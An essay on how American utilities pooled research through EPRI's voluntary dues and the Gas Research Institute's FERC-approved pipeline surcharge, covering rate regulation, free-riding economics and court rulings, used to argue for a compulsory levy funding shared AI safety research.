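# Pooled Research Paid for by Utility Customers: EPRI, the Gas Research Institute and the Case for an AI Safety Levy

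## Why utilities pooled research and how customers paid for it

From 1978 to 2004, American gas customers paid for a national research programme through a small charge on gas moved through interstate pipelines. Could a similar compulsory charge pay for AI safety research shared by the few rival companies that train the most capable general-purpose models? This research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. The companies compete hard, but a method that makes one company's systems safer will often work for the others too.

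Electric utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 and funded it through membership dues. The gas industry formed a counterpart, the non-profit Gas Research Institute (GRI), in 1976. The way regulators set a monopoly's prices allowed companies in both industries to recover most of the cost from their customers. The companies had reason to pool the research because a firm acting alone captures only a small part of its value.

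### How a regulated utility recovers its costs

A company that owns the only wires or gas mains in a district could charge far more than its service costs. American states have dealt with this since 1905 through public utility commissions, which approve the prices private utilities may charge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) does the same for interstate gas pipelines and wholesale electricity. Customers who pay these regulated prices are called ratepayers.

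The usual method is cost-of-service regulation: the regulator lets the utility charge enough to recover its approved costs plus a return on its investment. As Joskow and Schmalensee (2024), in *Cost of Service Regulation of Electricity Distribution Services in the U.S.*, describe it, the utility files for new prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The commission takes one year's accounts as its base, strikes out any cost that it finds unreasonable, and adds up the rest:

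R = O&M + D + (r × RAB) + F

R is the revenue the utility may collect in a year. O&M stands for operating and maintenance expenses, D for depreciation, and F for other costs such as property taxes. RAB is the rate base, roughly what the utility has invested in plant less the depreciation already charged, and r is the rate of return the commission allows on that base. The commission then divides R among customer classes and turns each share into prices.

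A teaching handout from the Institute of Public Utilities at Michigan State University (IPU, 2017) illustrates the calculation with small numbers. The rate base is 300. Shareholders supply half of it at 10 percent and lenders the other half at 8 percent, so the overall return is 9 percent, or 27. Expenses, including depreciation and taxes, come to 59, so the utility may collect 86.

If this utility spends 1 on research and the commission accepts it as an operating expense, expenses rise to 60, permitted revenue rises to 87, and the return stays at 27. Customers pay for the research, and shareholders neither gain nor lose, whatever the research finds. This is pass-through, the recovery of a company's cost from its customers through the price. By contrast, a firm in a competitive market that spends 1 on a failed project loses that 1. Sometimes utilities did better than break even on research.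 According to GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony by Congress's audit office, they used to earn a fixed rate of return on every research project that a state commission admitted to the rate base.

The protection was incomplete. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of state regulators, describes the rate of return as "authorized (not guaranteed)". Prices mostly stay fixed between rate cases, sometimes for years, so a new expense during that time comes out of profit unless the commission allows automatic recovery, as it commonly does for fuel. A commission can also refuse to let a company recover money it has already spent. Joskow and Schmalensee cite the Georgia commission, which in 2023 disallowed $3.3 billion of the cost of two nuclear units.

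Research is badly exposed to that last danger, because many projects fail and the regulator judges them after they have failed. In 1984, for example, FERC refused to let the Natural Gas Pipeline Company of America recover from customers what it had spent on three projects. The company had put about $1.5 million into studies for a coal gasification plant, $4.5 million into an option on a gas liquefaction project in Iran, and $6.7 million into a plan to bring gas from Alaska. It abandoned the first two, and the third came to nothing. FERC conceded that the company had acted prudently in a time of shortage, but left shareholders to bear the $12.7 million because the projects had never got beyond speculation and customers could not reasonably have expected to benefit (*Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development*, *Energy Law Journal*, 1985).

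FERC had already removed this risk for shared research. A 1977 order let a research organisation submit its programme and budget in advance, on behalf of the pipelines that supported it. Once FERC had approved GRI's budget, each member pipeline added the same charge to its price (1.25 cents per thousand cubic feet in 1985). State commissions had to accept that charge as a reasonable expense of the local gas companies that bought from the pipeline. FERC's *Research, Development, and Demonstration Funding* (1997), a proposed rule that reviews the history, presents the pipelines as mere conduits for money passing from customers to GRI.

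NARUC warns that guaranteed recovery of a particular expense can weaken a utility's incentive to control it, and a pipeline that only forwards other people's money has little reason to check what the money buys. That job then falls to the regulator, who may be poorly equipped for it. Charles Stalon, a FERC commissioner, told a gas research conference in 1984 that "regulatory agencies are not designed to make good decisions on research funding." He argued that their hearings are adversarial and put the burden of proof on the applicant, which is an awkward way to assess work whose results nobody yet knows.

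### Why firms underpay for research that all of them can use

Pass-through explains how utilities could afford research. The case for pooling it, and for compelling anyone to pay, is that firms otherwise spend less on research than would be best for society. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005) give the standard explanation in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*. Research often has the character of a public good. Its results also benefit firms that did not pay for it, so the firm that did pay captures only part of the gain. Uncertainty about results discourages spending further.

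A little algebra makes the shortfall exact. Suppose that an industry has n firms and that a research project costs c. If anyone carries it out, every firm gains b. The troublesome case is

b < c < nb

A research project can cost more than it is worth to any single firm but less than it is worth to all of them together. If a project costs $30 million and is worth $8 million to each of ten firms, the industry as a whole would gain $80 million, or $50 million after the cost. A firm that paid for the project alone would lose $22 million, so none would fund it.

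If all ten split the bill, each pays $3 million and comes out $5 million ahead. If one firm stays out and the other nine go on, it keeps the full $8 million, and the nine pay $3.33 million each. Benefiting from shared research without paying for it is called free riding. *The Trouble with Freeriders* (Haeri and Khawaja, 2012), a trade journal article, describes this as an old idea in political philosophy that Mancur Olson first worked out systematically in 1965.

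With these numbers, the unravelling could stop at four firms. Five firms would pay $6 million each and still come out $2 million ahead. Four would pay $7.5 million each and come out half a million ahead. Three would have to pay $10 million each for a benefit of $8 million, so they would give up. A group of four can therefore hold together, because each member knows that the project would end if it left. The other six would get the research for nothing. Every firm would rather be one of those six, so there may be no project while they wait for each other to sign.

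The minimum of four contributing firms applies only because the project is all or nothing. Most research programmes can be scaled down gradually. If benefits are proportional to spending, each dollar returns about 27 cents to the firm that spends it and $2.67 to the ten firms together. Each firm then loses money by contributing, whatever the others do, and voluntary funding falls to zero. William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board, told FERC at a public conference in March 1997 that everyone expects to enjoy the research without contributing, so there is no money and no research. He spoke on his own behalf, but his board seat gave him an interest in the matter. His logic is sound for a divisible programme that benefits all firms equally. It is too pessimistic where one large firm gains more than the whole project costs, since that firm will pay for it even if the others contribute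 nothing.

Pass-through changes this calculation, because a utility that recovers its $3 million share from ratepayers saves its shareholders nothing by withholding it. In the regulated era, each utility also had its own territory, so a neighbour that withheld its share could not use its lower costs to take customers. These two conditions largely explain how EPRI, relying only on voluntary dues, had members that produced nearly 70 percent of US utilities' electricity in the mid-1980s.

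AI developers have no such protection, so they face the ten-firm problem in full. No commission sets their prices or promises that they will recover what they spend. A developer that pays for shared research must either accept a lower margin or raise its price while competing with rivals that have paid nothing.

### Dues, surcharges and taxes

There are three common ways to raise the money, and they differ in how much choice they leave to those who pay.

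| | Voluntary dues | Regulator-approved surcharge | General tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the sum | Each member, for itself | The regulator, on the research body's application | The legislature, in its budget |
| Who pays | Member firms, and their customers where regulators allow pass-through | Customers of the network, by the unit delivered | Taxpayers |
| Who can leave | Any member | Nobody who still uses the network, if the charge covers every supplier | Nobody |

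EPRI set its dues in proportion to each member's electricity sales. Members could leave if the research wasn't useful, which gave EPRI a reason to make it useful, but they could also leave when it was. GAO found that utilities were cutting their dues or dropping out in the mid-1990s as they prepared for competition. Some research managers and officials then proposed a charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid, so that companies that did not pay for research would gain no advantage over those that did. Many utility managers disliked the idea of any new charge but told GAO that this one would be fairer than the dues.

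Economists call such a charge non-bypassable because every user of the network pays it, whichever supplier they choose. GRI's original surcharge did not meet that standard. Customers paid it only through pipelines that had joined GRI, and a pipeline could resign. In 1997 FERC proposed collecting part of GRI's money on all gas moving through interstate pipelines, whether or not the pipelines were members. Donald Santa, a FERC commissioner, supported opening the question but called the proposed charge a "tax" and asked why gas needed a mandate when EPRI had never had one. His question is a fair one for any compulsory scheme, and the answer depends on how much of the research would continue without compulsion.

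A real tax spreads the cost most widely and leaves firms no way to free ride on each other. In *Should Ratepayers Fund Innovation?*, Coyne, Yardley and Pryciak favor tax funding for early, high-risk research and for work with large spillovers, and customer funding where the benefits go largely to utility customers. The three are consultants, and Canadian gas and electricity associations supported their research, so their wider enthusiasm for customer funding calls for some caution. FERC reasoned in much the same way in 1978, when it held that gas consumers, taxpayers and the gas companies all stood to gain from GRI's work and should all contribute.

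Paying for research through taxes avoids the free-rider problem but does not guarantee steady funding, because a legislature can cut research for reasons unrelated to its value. By GAO's count, federal money for electricity research rose about 15 percent between fiscal years 1993 and 1995, then fell about 30 percent by 1998. GAO attributed the fall mainly to Congress's drive to reduce the federal budget.

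### Why safety research fits the pattern

The Public Services International Research Unit (PSIRU) at the University of Greenwich observed in a paper on British gas research that the difficulty of capturing the benefits of research becomes "even more acute" in environment and safety.

The first is that an accident at one firm can hurt its rivals. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, federal regulators imposed new requirements on reactor operators across the country, including those that had run their plants well. Suppose an accident would cost the firm responsible $20 million and each of nine competitors $10 million, through lost public trust and stricter rules. The industry would lose $110 million in total. A precaution that lowers the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points is worth $2 million to the firm and $11 million to the industry.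 If it costs $5 million, the firm will not pay for it. Neither estimate of the precaution's value includes harm to bystanders. The argument depends on whom the public blames. If customers blame the one company and not the technology, its competitors may gain business, and they lose their reason to pay for its safety.

The other reason is that a safety method, once found, usually costs little to copy and is useful to the whole industry. In the early 1980s electric utilities had to find out which of as many as 35 million oil-filled transformers contained PCBs, a class of toxic chemicals. The *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development* lists a simple field test kit among the results of EPRI's work on the problem. Any utility could use the kit, and no utility lost anything when another used it. The same would be true of a test for whether an AI model can help someone build a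 weapon, since every developer has models to check and one developer's use of the test would not make it less useful to another.

Some safety work needs no levy. If customers will pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes, the developer captures the benefit, b exceeds c, and it has reason to do the work anyway. In 1997 FERC proposed a similar distinction for gas research. It would have reserved compulsory funding for "core" research, with benefits that spread widely among gas consumers and that no sector of the industry could readily capture, and left all other GRI research to voluntary payment. GRI identified $90 million of its 1997 projects in the areas FERC gave as examples of core research, which included safety, environmental research, basic research, new gas supplies and energy efficiency. Research on engines for gas-powered vehicles, which had obvious buyers, would probably have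 depended on voluntary payments.

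## The Electric Power Research Institute and its voluntary dues

For most of their first century, American electric utilities left research to their equipment suppliers, chiefly General Electric and Westinghouse. Lee and Loftness (1987), in *Managing Electrotechnology Innovation in the USA*, attribute this partly to regulation. State commissions scrutinised any research that a utility paid for directly. Manufacturers could recover their research costs in the price of equipment such as turbines, so utility customers still paid for research, but the utilities had less to defend.

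The arrangement weakened in the late 1960s. Antitrust enforcement against price fixing increased competition among manufacturers, and foreign suppliers, some of them subsidized by their governments, undercut their prices. The manufacturers reviewed what each research project earned them and found that some projects mainly helped their customers. Knowing how to build a high-voltage transmission line, for instance, was of little use to a company that made high-voltage equipment. Utilities also published their own findings on such questions, so no manufacturer could gain an edge from them. Utilities that wanted this research would have to pay for it themselves.

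### The blackout, the bill and the bargain

William Lewis, a consulting engineer, and Jesse Hobson of the Stanford Research Institute proposed a common research body in 1954, but little came of it. In 1963 Joseph Swidler, chairman of the Federal Power Commission (FERC's predecessor), pressed the idea on the Edison Electric Institute, the private utilities' trade association. By the spring of 1965 private utilities, public utilities and federal power agencies had formed an Electric Research Council, although the private and public sides had feuded on and off since the 1920s. The council had almost no staff. According to EPRI Journal's *EPRI's 20th Anniversary* (1993), early attempts to raise money project by project fell far short of what the work needed. Around 1971 the council's research cost $7 million to $10 million a year.

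On 9 November 1965 a relay opened at Niagara Falls and overloaded other transmission lines. The resulting blackout spread through much of the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, including New York City. Chauncey Starr, EPRI's first president, said in EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) that he thought the blackout could be seen as the institute's real origin. The link was indirect, since the Electric Research Council already existed and the industry's most immediate response was a reliability council, founded in 1968. But the blackout also led to congressional hearings, which revealed that no group had overall responsibility for the technical performance of the country's interconnected power systems.

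In 1971 Senator Warren Magnuson of Washington, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina introduced a bill to create a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. Lee and Loftness give the rate as 0.15 mill (0.015 cents) per kilowatt-hour, so a household using 500 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid 7.5 cents a month. American utilities generated about 1.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1971, so the tax would have raised about $240 million a year, at least 24 times what the council was spending.

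The industry's own estimate of its research needs was higher still. In June 1971 a task force of the Electric Research Council published a plan, the Green Book, for about $30 billion of research by 2000, or roughly $1 billion a year, including any government contribution. The council also recommended a new institute to manage the work.

Utility executives loathed the idea of federal control, but many were also unenthusiastic about an industry research institute. Shearon Harris, who ran Carolina Power & Light and was president of the Edison Electric Institute, recalled that the executives all wanted to know how soon a million dollars would buy something their customers could see. Harris asked Senators Magnuson and Hollings to hold the bill for a year while the industry set up its own research body, and promised to come back and support the bill himself if that failed. They agreed but remained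 sceptical.

Harris and his allies then had to recruit from 183 private companies, 900 cooperatives and 3,000 members of the public utilities' association. He could now tell their chief executives that they had one year to build something they would control. Robert Bell of Consolidated Edison, who served on the Green Book task force, said the hope of an equivalent of AT&T's Bell Laboratories was the carrot, "but the Magnuson bill was the stick."

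The founders incorporated EPRI in the spring of 1972. Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, became its first employee on 1 January 1973. The utilities initially committed $60 million. That February Starr went to testify before Magnuson's committee. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader spoke first, calling the institute a sham meant to hold off the federal agency and predicting that utilities would never support it. He had a point about the motive, but the utilities did support the institute, and the bill went no further.

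### How a utility paid its dues

EPRI got its money directly from its members, and someone could refuse the funding at every step. It never had a FERC surcharge like the Gas Research Institute's.

Each utility chose whether to join EPRI, since no law or regulator required it to. EPRI set each member's dues by a formula based on revenue and electricity sales. In 1982, EPRI had $270 million. If all of that came from dues, and dues were proportional to sales alone, a utility with 2% of the members' total sales would have owed $5.4 million that year.

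A utility recorded its EPRI dues as an expense and, in its next rate case, asked the state commission to let it recover the money from customers. Most municipal and cooperative utilities set their own prices and could skip this step.

Private utilities could not be sure that state commissions would let them recover their dues through customers' rates. Commissions had often reasoned that current customers should not pay to develop technology for future ones. Before the institute existed, Harris therefore took his plan to George Bloom of the Pennsylvania commission, who was president of NARUC, the state regulators' association. At its convention in the autumn of 1971, NARUC passed a resolution that endorsed the plan and prepared the way for utilities to recover the cost in their rates. The resolution was not binding, and the share of research costs that commissions allowed continued to vary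 from state to state.

After a refusal, shareholders would have had to pay the dues. The utility in the example would have had to absorb $5.4 million a year or resign from EPRI, though it could still have used much of the research after resigning. EPRI (1981), in a paper about its Advisory Council, noted that its technical information was available to the public on request. A utility that served several states would have had to absorb only the refusing state's share.

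EPRI gave the commissions a place in the organisation by having NARUC appoint seven of the 25 members of its Advisory Council to speak for ratepayers. It also avoided work that might have made its dues contentious. It did not study utilities' finances or management, and in its early years it refused to supply witnesses to either side in a regulatory case. When NARUC asked it to study how utilities should design their prices, it agreed "very reluctantly", in Starr's words. This caution protected the dues, because customers have less reason to pay for a body that also engages in politics. In *Ratepayers funding Edison Electric Institute and other organizations*, Anderson, Kasper and Pomerantz (2017) attack utilities on that ground for charging customers for the utilities' Edison Electric Institute dues.

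Commissions also wanted to see a return. In 1985 the *Report of the Committee on Energy Research and Development* listed 19 examples of EPRI's recent work as the kind of evidence regulators should consider when judging whether the benefits justified the expense. One was a corporate planning computer model that EPRI had distributed to about 25 utilities. It had reportedly saved some of them as much as $2 million to $3 million a year, which would have covered about half the dues of the utility in the example. Long-range research rarely produces a savings figure in time for the next rate case.

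### Growth to 1993

In its first year EPRI struggled to spend its money, which had begun to pile up in the bank. Starr chose to contract out the work rather than build laboratories. By the end of 1973 a staff of 100 was managing more than 150 projects worth over $164 million in total.

| | Annual funding | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Electric Research Council, about 1971 | $7 million to $10 million | Almost no staff |
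| EPRI, 1972–73 | $60 million (initial commitment) | One employee in January 1973 |
| EPRI, early 1978 | About $220 million | Nearly 420 staff, more than 900 projects |
| EPRI, 1982 | $270 million | 650 sponsors with about 70 percent of US generating capacity |

The increase between 1978 and 1982 is smaller than it looks, because consumer prices rose by almost half in those four years. High energy prices had held down demand for electricity, which also held down dues because they were tied to sales and revenue. Floyd Culler, who succeeded Starr in 1978, campaigned among chief executives for a higher dues formula, but the inflation-adjusted budget still fell slightly for part of his term. Culler had to persuade the utilities that would pay the higher dues, whereas a regulator can approve a higher surcharge to cover a shortfall.

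The members' needs also changed what the money bought. EPRI began with long-range research, but its members ran into trouble with new pollution controls and, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, with their reactors, and they wanted help at once. When colleagues objected, Culler would answer, "How can we say no?", since the members were EPRI's clients. Larry Papay, a former utility executive who had sat on EPRI's research committee, thought the institute had met the need well but had consciously let longer-term research suffer.

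By the end of 1984 EPRI had authorised research with a total estimated cost of nearly $4 billion. Its budget grew substantially over its first two decades, and by 1992 it included money from "tailored collaboration", an arrangement begun around 1990 that let members supplement their dues with payments for technical areas they chose. This money was less of a common pool than the dues were, because members paid it only for the research they wanted, more as customers than as contributors.

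The voluntary scheme raised nearly as much money as the tax it replaced would have. American utilities generated about 2.24 trillion kilowatt-hours in 1982, so a tax of 0.15 mill per kilowatt-hour would have raised $336 million. EPRI had $270 million, about four-fifths of that amount, from utilities with about 70 percent of the industry's capacity. If all of EPRI's money came from dues and the members' share of output matched their share of capacity, they paid about 0.17 mill per kilowatt-hour, slightly more than they would have paid under the tax. However, Congress might have raised the tax rate during a decade of inflation.

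### Whether the threat of a tax made pooling work

The people who founded EPRI mostly credited the senators with its creation. Their accounts may be biased, since much of the testimony comes from EPRI's house magazine, and Robert Loftness, co-author of the 1987 history, had run EPRI's Washington office. Still, the timing supports them. Seventeen years of argument had produced a council that spent at most $10 million a year, but within about two years of the bill the utilities had committed $60 million.

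Other evidence suggests that the bill hastened something already under way. Lee and Loftness write only that it "greatly accelerated" EPRI's creation, which the industry's own study had recommended. Utilities were also raising some $300 million among themselves to help fund a demonstration of the fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. They did so as partners of the government, without the threat of a tax. But that was a single project with a definite product, and much easier to sell to a chief executive than a general research programme.

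In the ten-firm example from the previous section, the project costs $30 million and is worth $8 million to each firm, and a group of four can stay together without a threat. Now suppose that the legislature will tax every firm $3 million unless at least eight of them join, and that the government's version of the research is worth only $4 million to each. Each member of a group of eight pays $3.75 million and comes out $4.25 million ahead. If one leaves, the legislature imposes the tax and that firm comes out only $1 million ahead, so it is better off staying. A ninth member could leave without triggering the tax, because eight would remain. The threat enlarges the group, but only to the size that the legislature requires. Something similar may have happened with EPRI, where utilities with about 30 percent of the country's generating capacity stayed outside and paid neither tax nor dues.

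The threat of legislation could motivate utilities to pay only while it lasted, and it faded once the senators dropped their bill. Meanwhile, the federal government built a large energy research programme out of general taxation, with support rising from $556 million in fiscal year 1971 to $3.6 billion in 1980, according to figures that Lee and Loftness reproduce. By the late 1970s, utilities that had paid EPRI to keep the government out of energy research had therefore lost that reason to pay, but they were paying more than ever.

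Pass-through explains this better, because shareholders had nothing to gain from quitting when customers paid the dues. NARUC passed its resolution in the same year that the senators introduced their tax bill, so the timing cannot show how much the regulators' consent, rather than the bill, got EPRI started. But that consent does help explain why members stayed after the bill was gone.

The utilities' separate territories also mattered. The manufacturers served the same industry and understood the same technical problems, but they competed with each other and lost interest in research that their rivals could use. The utilities took up that research because a neighbouring utility could use the results without taking their customers. The cuts and departures of the mid-1990s, as competition approached, fit this pattern.

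The bill probably explains why EPRI appeared so quickly and started so large. Over the next twenty years, it mattered less than the utilities' protected territories and their ability to pass dues on to customers. AI developers have neither advantage. If a government threatened them with a levy, they might found a research institute within a year, but the government would have to maintain the threat to keep them paying.

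## How the gas surcharge worked from 1978 to 1992

The gas industry pooled its research during a shortage, four years after the electric utilities pooled theirs. Gas supplied about a third of the country's energy, as Senator Adlai Stevenson noted when he opened the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Revised Rates for New Natural Gas* (1976). Demand exceeded supply from the late 1960s, and the gap widened through the 1970s. Economists generally blame federal price controls, which kept interstate gas so cheap that people were encouraged to burn it and producers had little reason to look for more.

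Pipelines that ran short of gas had to cut off some customers. The Federal Power Commission (FERC's predecessor) adopted a plan for El Paso Natural Gas, which served California, that rationed gas by how customers used it. The California Public Utilities Commission (1975) noted that state law now required it to draw up its own ranking. According to *The Emerging Federal Role* (1980), the shortages gave federal regulators growing influence over gas users, on whom they had previously had little effect.

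Regulators also became willing to charge current customers for future gas supplies. In *Public Service Commission for the State of New York v. FPC* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a temporary order that let pipelines include in the rate base money they had advanced for new supplies. The judges thought the experiment was justifiable in a "critical shortage". A charge for research would expose customers to the same kind of risk, but with success less likely.

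### A research institute with no laboratories

The American Gas Association, a trade body, had sponsored shared research since 1923 and had about 90 projects by 1976. On 17 June 1976 the Federal Power Commission proposed a rule that would make research costs easier to recover. In the proposal, quoted in *Public Service Co. of Colorado v. Public Utilities Commission* (Erickson, 1982), the commission welcomed the electric utilities' support for EPRI but said it had "not yet seen the level of concentrated and coordinated effort" it wanted from the gas industry.

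Three weeks later, on 8 July, the industry incorporated GRI in Illinois. FERC's 1997 history describes this as a response to the final rule, Order No. 566, but the commission did not issue that order until 3 June 1977. Even the proposal cannot be the whole explanation, because two gas trade associations had studied the idea before GRI was incorporated. The industry and its regulator probably developed the institute and its funding at the same time. Senators had threatened the electric utilities with a tax, whereas the gas companies stood to recover their costs with very little risk.

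GRI planned and managed research but, much like EPRI, contracted all of it out to laboratories, universities and others. By March 1979 it had 190 members: 28 interstate pipelines, 136 distribution companies, 24 municipal utilities and two associates (Van Pelt, 1981, *Public Utilities Commission of the State of Colorado v. FERC*).

Order No. 566 protected the pipelines by letting GRI seek advance approval on behalf of them all. The application had to include evidence that the research had "a reasonable chance of benefitting the ratepayer in a reasonable period of time". It also had to cover five years so that FERC could see where the work was heading. FERC gave firm approval only for the first year and could reopen each later year when it came.

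FERC did not give this protection to everything that companies called research. In February 1980 it denied the pipeline company Texas Eastern advance approval to spend $3,484,000 on producing gas from coal seams in Alabama. Three partners were willing to pay three-quarters of the project's cost, apparently with ordinary financing. The gas would cost an estimated $1.75 per thousand cubic feet (Mcf), well below the price FERC expected it to fetch. FERC concluded that the project could go ahead without special treatment and would teach other producers little. Broadstone, Decker, Buck and colleagues (1980), in *Report of the Research and Development Committee*, read the decision as a general rule limiting special treatment to projects that would be infeasible without it. They were energy lawyers, and Broadstone, the committee's chair, also represented GRI in court.

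### Why FERC spread the cost so widely

FERC approved GRI's first programme on 22 March 1978, in Opinion No. 11. It decided to spread the cost "as evenly as possible and over the broadest possible base" of gas service, because it expected the benefits to spread just as widely. If a better furnace cuts one household's use of gas, more is left for everyone else on the network, including people who keep their old furnaces. No pipeline could reserve that gain for its own customers. Customers therefore paid a uniform charge on each unit of gas, whichever member pipeline carried it.

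A broad base also kept the charge low and the income steady. If half the gas had been exempt, the rate on the rest would have had to double to raise the same sum, and the customers who still paid would have had good reason to object.

The surcharge never achieved FERC's aim of having taxpayers and gas companies contribute alongside customers. A surcharge on a regulated price falls on customers, and FERC rejected proposals to make pipeline shareholders pay. Colorado's utility commission complained that customers supplied GRI's whole budget while the gas companies held all the votes.

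The surcharge also covered less gas than FERC wanted. FERC's authority covered interstate pipelines, so gas that stayed within one state was not charged unless its seller agreed to pay. Western Slope Gas, a Colorado member of GRI, had agreed, but only if state regulators let it pass the charge straight on to customers, and they unanimously refused. In 1980 the surcharge applied to about 11.5 trillion of the roughly 20 trillion cubic feet of gas Americans used, leaving more than two-fifths uncharged.

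### Following the money through 1980

In 1979 GRI applied for the third time, with a programme for 1980 and a plan running to 1984. FERC's staff and an advisory board at the Department of Energy each wrote a report recommending approval. California asked GRI to get more money from equipment manufacturers and to give higher priority to the environmental side of its supply research. A neighbourhood group from Charlottesville, Virginia, speaking for low-income consumers, argued that GRI gave consumers too little voice. FERC disagreed, but repeated that consumer members of GRI's advisory bodies must have a real chance to take part. It also ordered a further report on why GRI's administrative costs were rising.

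On 2 October 1979, in Opinion No. 64, FERC approved the programme with minor exceptions and fixed the sum that GRI could raise. Dividing this by the gas that would carry the charge gave the rate:

$55,395,000 ÷ 11,486,000,000 Mcf = $0.0048 per Mcf

The member pipelines filed new price schedules and began charging 0.48 cents per Mcf on 1 January 1980. A typical household, using 125 Mcf a year for heating, hot water and cooling, would pay about 60 cents for the year.

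Each pipeline owed GRI a fixed share of the annual budget, regardless of how much it collected through the surcharge. If shares were proportional to the volume of gas carried, a pipeline that was expected to carry 5 percent of the gas would have owed about $2.8 million for 1980. If it carried a tenth less than expected, it would have collected only about $2.5 million and had to cover the rest itself. This gave GRI a predictable income. The pipelines accepted the risk while they could sell at full price, but it became a serious burden when competition forced them to give discounts.

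Most households bought their gas from a local distributor, which had to pass the charge on to them. Public Service Company of Colorado and Western Slope began paying the charge to their interstate supplier in January 1979, and their bills for it that year came to $759,278. They asked the state commission to add it to a monthly adjustment that passed changes in the price of gas to customers. The commission refused. It accepted that federal law obliged it to treat the charge as a reasonable expense, but it wanted to wait for each company's next general rate case, when it could check whether savings elsewhere had offset the cost. In Erickson's 1982 opinion, Colorado's Supreme Court held that the commission had the discretion to wait.

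The commission recognized the expense in January 1980, a year after Public Service had started paying it. It allowed 0.35 cents per Mcf, the 1979 rate, although the federal charge had already risen to 0.48 cents. A state could not overrule the surcharge, but by controlling when a local company recovered the expense, it could leave the company out of pocket for a while.

### How large the charge became

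The charge rose more than twelvefold in its first ten years, or about sevenfold after inflation.

| Year | Charge per Mcf | GRI's annual budget | Yearly cost to a household using 125 Mcf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.12 cents | About $14 million (estimate) | 15 cents |
| 1979 | 0.35 cents | About $40 million (estimate) | 44 cents |
| 1980 | 0.48 cents | $55.4 million approved | 60 cents |
| 1988 | 1.51 cents | $175 million requested, at 1.59 cents | $1.89 |
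| Early 1992 | 1.51 cents | About $200 million | $1.89 |

The estimates multiply each year's charge by the volume of gas that carried it in 1980, so they are only rough.

The 1988 budget gives some idea of how much FERC changed GRI's proposals. According to Silberman (1989), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, GRI asked for a surcharge of 1.59 cents and FERC approved 1.51. FERC also limited the number of units in field tests and removed two projects, a climate prediction model and work at Sweden's Siljan crater. It rejected its staff's proposal that manufacturers pay half the cost of the field tests. If the surcharge was to cover the full $175 million, the lower rate cut GRI's request by about $9 million, or 5 percent.

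In 1992 the trade magazine Oil & Gas Journal reported that the charge supported a $200 million programme. At 1.51 cents per Mcf, that implies a volume of about 13.2 trillion cubic feet:

$200,000,000 ÷ $0.0151 = 13,245,000,000 Mcf

This is about two-thirds of the gas Americans used in 1991. The request for 1988 implies a smaller volume, about 11 trillion cubic feet. Pipelines may have carried more gas by 1992, or GRI may have paid for part of its programme with other income. GRI was then proposing a replacement charge that would have raised about $190 million a year. Raising that much at the old rate would have required 12.6 trillion cubic feet. On any of these figures, a household's share of the national programme would have been less than two dollars a year.

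### Appliance research and the 1981 ruling

FERC regulated pipelines, but GRI spent much of the money on research into equipment that no pipeline would own, such as furnaces, heat pumps, fuel cells and solar equipment. Colorado's utility commission challenged the 1980 programme in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. The commission argued that FERC had no authority over GRI, which was not a gas company, and that gas customers should not have to pay for research in 26 areas that had nothing to do with producing, moving or selling gas.

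The court rejected both arguments in 1981. Writing for the judges, Van Pelt reasoned that FERC was regulating the pipelines' prices, which it clearly had the power to do, and that GRI's single application simply saved 29 pipelines from filing one each. The court also found that all 26 areas had conservation as their broad aim. Customers who burned less gas would leave more for others and hold prices down, so the research served the purposes of federal gas law even when it dealt with gas use in the home. Colorado had not argued that the projects would fail or that customers would not benefit if they succeeded.

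A few months earlier, the court had struck down FERC's plan for the Great Plains coal gasification plant in North Dakota. The plant would have cost more than $1 billion, and gas customers would have guaranteed its debt. Van Pelt distinguished GRI's programme from Great Plains because the programme spread its money over many kinds of research and included no commercial demonstration plant.

### Who had to benefit

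The 1981 decision depended on gas being scarce. Congress had begun to lift controls on producers' prices in 1978, and by the late 1980s gas was plentiful and GRI wanted to find new uses for it. In its 1988 budget, GRI proposed to spend more than $82 million, over half of its spending on research contracts, on appliances and other equipment for using gas. Almost $19 million of this was for industry, mainly for uses where other fuels could not easily replace gas.

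The Process Gas Consumers Group, which represented industrial customers, objected that its members were paying to create rival buyers for the gas they used, which would push up its price. FERC replied that carrying more gas would spread the pipelines' fixed costs over more units and lower the cost of transport for everyone.

Silberman was not persuaded, because transport, according to an earlier case, made up only 15 percent of the average customer's bill and the gas itself 85 percent. At those proportions, a 1 percent rise in the price of gas would cancel out a fall of almost 6 percent in the cost of transport, so FERC could not simply assume that customers would benefit overall.

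FERC's own regulations required that research have a reasonable chance of benefiting ratepayers in a reasonable time, and the court's 1989 ruling interpreted this requirement more strictly. FERC had to find that a project, if it worked, would on balance benefit the existing classes of customers who were paying for it. Silberman compared charging customers for research that might harm them to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army." FERC could count those customers' savings from better equipment, but not the savings of people who switched to gas from another fuel. It had to weigh these benefits against the cost of the research and any rise in the price of gas.

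He asked only for a common-sense judgement about whether each project's aims fitted the interests of the people paying, not for a detailed calculation. After the ruling, GRI estimated that its research on gas equipment would raise national demand by 1.1 trillion cubic feet and the price by 15 cents per dekatherm, a unit of heat roughly equal to one Mcf. Cheaper transport would offset 8.3 cents of that, leaving customers 6.7 cents per dekatherm worse off before counting any savings from better equipment. For the household using 125 Mcf, the loss would be about $8.60 a year, more than four times the $1.89 it paid in surcharge.

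FERC accepted GRI's analysis and approved the whole programme again. The industrial customers went back to court, and Wald (1991), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, upheld most of it. Improvements to equipment that customers already used easily passed the court's review, since GRI expected them to save consumers $2.4 billion while adding little to demand. Most projects to develop additional equipment for existing customers, such as gas-powered cooling for homes with gas heating, also passed. GRI had wrongly counted savings for people new to gas, but more than half the savings went to existing customers. Even the weakest project in this group that passed had expected benefits of $2.60 for each dollar of cost, so its benefits would still have exceeded its cost if half of them were excluded.

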